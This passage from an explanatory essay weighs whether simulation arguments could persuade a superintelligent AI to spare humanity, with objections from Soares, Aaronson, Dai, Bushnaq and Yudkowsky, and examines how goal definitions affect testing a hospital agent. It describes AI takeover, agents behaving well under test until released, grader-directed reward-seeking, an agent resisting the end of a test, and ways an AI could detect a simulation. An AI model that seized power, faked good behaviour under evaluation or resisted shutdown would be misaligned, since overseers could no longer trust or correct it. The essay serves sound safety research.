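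The argument for acting as though one were unsimulated can still seem to apply, but Matolcsi doubts a version of it about humans. In that version, we can settle the whole universe if we are in base reality but will probably get only a server if we are in a simulation, so our actions matter far more in base reality. He calls this the inverse of Pascal's wager, because the higher stakes come with the possibility that nobody made our world. He doubts the conclusion because the simulators' universe may be vastly bigger than ours, and even a tiny share of it could be worth more than everything we can see.

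The AI also has to compare what this particular choice changes in each case. If it is unsimulated, it controls much more, but Matolcsi asks it to give up only one planet. If it is simulated, it gains ten planets by agreeing.

An AI with a limited goal would be easier to bargain with. If an AI wants only to survive or to finish a bounded task, Matolcsi would guarantee its success if it builds a successor that shares humanity's goals and hands over power. It would get a 50 per cent chance if it merely spares people, and at most 25 per cent if it harms them unnecessarily. Suppose the workshop agent has the base-reality goal, the 20 per cent probability it gives to being simulated is entirely for simulations with these offers, and sparing people or handing over power wouldn't endanger the ten paperclips on its bench. The offers then raise its probability of success from 0.799 to about 0.999 if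 it hands over power, about 0.899 if it merely spares people, and at most about 0.849 if it harms them unnecessarily. On the surrounding-world reading, if the paperclips don't have to last, its probability of success is already 0.999, so the offers add almost nothing, but it also has little reason to take over the world.

### Whether anyone would pay

Nate Soares had argued against earlier versions of this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He accepted that some copies of an AI may be in simulations, but saw no particular reason why the simulators would reward it for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that an AI about to take over would ask who might want to simulate that moment. He thinks the descendants of a humanity that survived it are a likely answer, and he published his proposal partly so that an AI could find it and take it as evidence.

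Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raises a difficulty for this answer in *On whether we're living in a simulation*. A simulation has to run on a computer that fits inside the simulators' universe, so the simulated universe is presumably smaller than theirs. If we are simulated, our simulators live in a larger universe and are not our descendants. But Matolcsi's proposal needs the simulators to be a civilization like ours, not our descendants, and the simulations only have to fool an AI that hasn't yet left its planet. He also suggests giving some simulations a much smaller universe, so that an AI will suspect a bigger one outside.

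In comments under Matolcsi's proposal, Soares argued that the outcome depends on whether the surviving humans can offer enough in trade, not on the simulations or how many there are. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, quantum events continually split the world into branches, and humanity might survive in some of them. Soares considered the case where survival would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Survivors would then exist in about one branch in 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²². Their branches would have so little weight compared with those in which humanity dies that even if the survivors offered everything they had, they could hardly buy a single star for the humans in the other branches.

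Soares explained that he chose 75 to mark the point where payment fails, not to estimate our chances. Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that our chances must be far better than that. Someone's illness or a change in the weather can affect how much safety research gets done, and people who work on AI safety presumably believe such things alter humanity's chances by more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago. But the earlier the branches separated, the more doomed populations the survivors would have to rescue, and the less they might care about any one of them.

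The AI may also lose more than one planet, because keeping the Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space while distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the loss at about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe for each year of delay, or at most one in 100 million if alien civilizations are also expanding. He thinks enough people would give up one part in ten million to save everyone they know.

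People who commit to such a scheme might change their minds afterwards. The commenter Wei Dai doubts that anyone can bind their future self to it, and compares the commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune on toys. Dai answers that a small share may not feel small to people who value each additional planet as much as the one before.

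Lucius Bushnaq objects that an AI can run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate many young AIs that face no reward or punishment, so that a young AI wondering about its situation would expect to be free to pursue its goals. If humans have a chance *p* of winning and would then run *s* simulations, the AI needs to run only about *sp*/*p*′ simulations to reduce a young AI's probability of being in a human simulation to *p*′. For example, if humans have one chance in a thousand of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI can reduce that probability to 1 per cent by running 100,000.

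On the base-reality reading, though, these extra simulations don't change the decision if they neither reward nor punish the AI. They lower the probability of being in a human simulation and the probability of being in base reality by the same factor, so the comparison between ten planets in the first case and one in the second comes out as before. The extra simulations can matter on the surrounding-world reading, because an AI in one of them would gain a simulated planet by seizing the Earth, if the program ran long enough for it to enjoy the planet.

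Matolcsi replies similarly that running simulations takes few resources compared with what must be given to the AIs in them. An AI that values all planets equally won't give up more than one planet to gain one, whereas some humans would give up many more to save the Earth. Bushnaq himself doubts that a race to run simulations would be necessary. He expects a sensible AI to offer humanity a share in proportion to its chance of having won, which might give us a year instead of a billion years.

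### Whether the AI would be fooled

Another proposal is to move an AI through a series of simulations during development, so that it never knows whether it has reached the real world. A commenter under *Superintelligence 12* compares such an AI to the innermost of a set of Russian dolls.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligent AI to notice that the real world is the first place it has seen that is large enough to explain how it came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than it needs. It could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch how the market responded. In the real world, a billion intelligent trades might follow within a day, which its developers would find very hard to fake.

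These tests work against developers with ordinary computers, but Matolcsi's simulators have the resources of many galaxies and could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning. His rules also require the AI to commit before it runs such tests. An AI could still run them in secret, or decide it would rather know the answer than be eligible for the reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even a superintelligence might wonder whether the whole universe is simulated. But they see no reason for it to think that beings outside the universe would want it to spare humans. It would have to weigh that remote possibility against equally remote ones, such as aliens who would be upset if it spared humans, and against the immediate usefulness of the Earth's resources.

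If the possible simulators were balanced in this way, their rewards would cancel out on every reading. Matolcsi answers that they aren't balanced, because some humans have said what they would reward, while we have heard nothing from the aliens. But the simulators could also be AIs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a speculative case in which AIs expect future AIs to take over and reward them for helping. An AI that thought such successors were running its simulation might have a reason to act against humanity.

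### What each reading costs a designer

If the hospital agent has the surrounding-world goal, its developers can learn a good deal by testing it in a simulated ward. Once the simulation regularly causes the agent's observations, the simulated patients count as patients, so the agent has the same reason to treat them well as it would in a real ward. It can also finish its work without determining whether its world is simulated. However, its owners may get nothing they want, because someone who moved the agent permanently to a simulated ward could satisfy its goal there while the real patients went untreated. The agent would also have a reason to prevent its developers from ending a test if doing so would destroy the patients it had just cured.

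This reason can distort the test. An agent that expects its developers to stop the program if it misbehaves may behave better in the test than it would in a ward that nobody could switch off. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and notes that a model may do this to protect some other objective. Developers could reduce the distortion by running the simulation for a fixed time whatever the agent does, provided the agent believes they will do so.

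Under the base-reality reading, the agent protects the patients if the hospital is in base reality, but tests of the agent become much harder to interpret. Suppose checking a prescription uses computing time that is real even in a simulation and that the agent values at 10 units. The check is worth 100 units to a real patient and nothing to a simulated one. If p is the agent's probability that it is in a simulation, it should check only if 100(1 − p) is greater than 10, so p must be below 90 per cent. The agent therefore skips the check in a test that it is 95 per cent sure is simulated, but checks every time in a real ward where it puts p at only 5 per cent.

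Its developers would wrongly conclude from the test that it was careless. They could just as easily mistake a harmful agent for a safe one. An agent with harmful plans for the real hospital would gain nothing by carrying them out on simulated patients, and would have a strong reason to behave well until its developers released it. Evaluation awareness therefore matters more on this reading, because it changes what the agent thinks is at stake as well as who it thinks is watching.

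Developers could try to convince the agent that the test is real. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) points out that behavioural tests of this sort depend on giving the model false beliefs, such as that nobody is monitoring it. Developers can do this by training the model on invented documents that assert the belief, or by writing the beginning of its reasoning. But an agent that knew its developers did this would have reason to distrust its evidence that any ward was real. If it were in a real hospital and came to think it was more than 90 per cent likely to be in a simulation, it would stop checking real prescriptions.

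The base-reality reading also means that if the designers' own world is a simulation, the agent's goal has nothing to do with them or their patients. The more evidence the agent finds that their world is simulated, the less it will do for anyone in the hospital.

The origin-world reading avoids that problem for an agent that learned its words from people in the designers' world. Its goal is about patients there, whether or not that world is simulated. But testing the agent in a simulated ward has the same difficulty as under the base-reality reading, because the simulated patients don't count and the agent's care depends on whether it thinks somebody has moved it into a simulation. If the agent instead learned all its concepts in simulated wards, tests there show how it treats simulated patients, but not how it will treat real ones, who don't count toward its goal.

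Designers could state that real and simulated patients both count. What happens to patients in tests would then matter to the agent's goal, as would what happens in the hospital. This is fairly safe when the goal is for one named person to recover in each setting. But if the goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, the agent could do best by ignoring the hospital and running a simulation full of people with mild colds.
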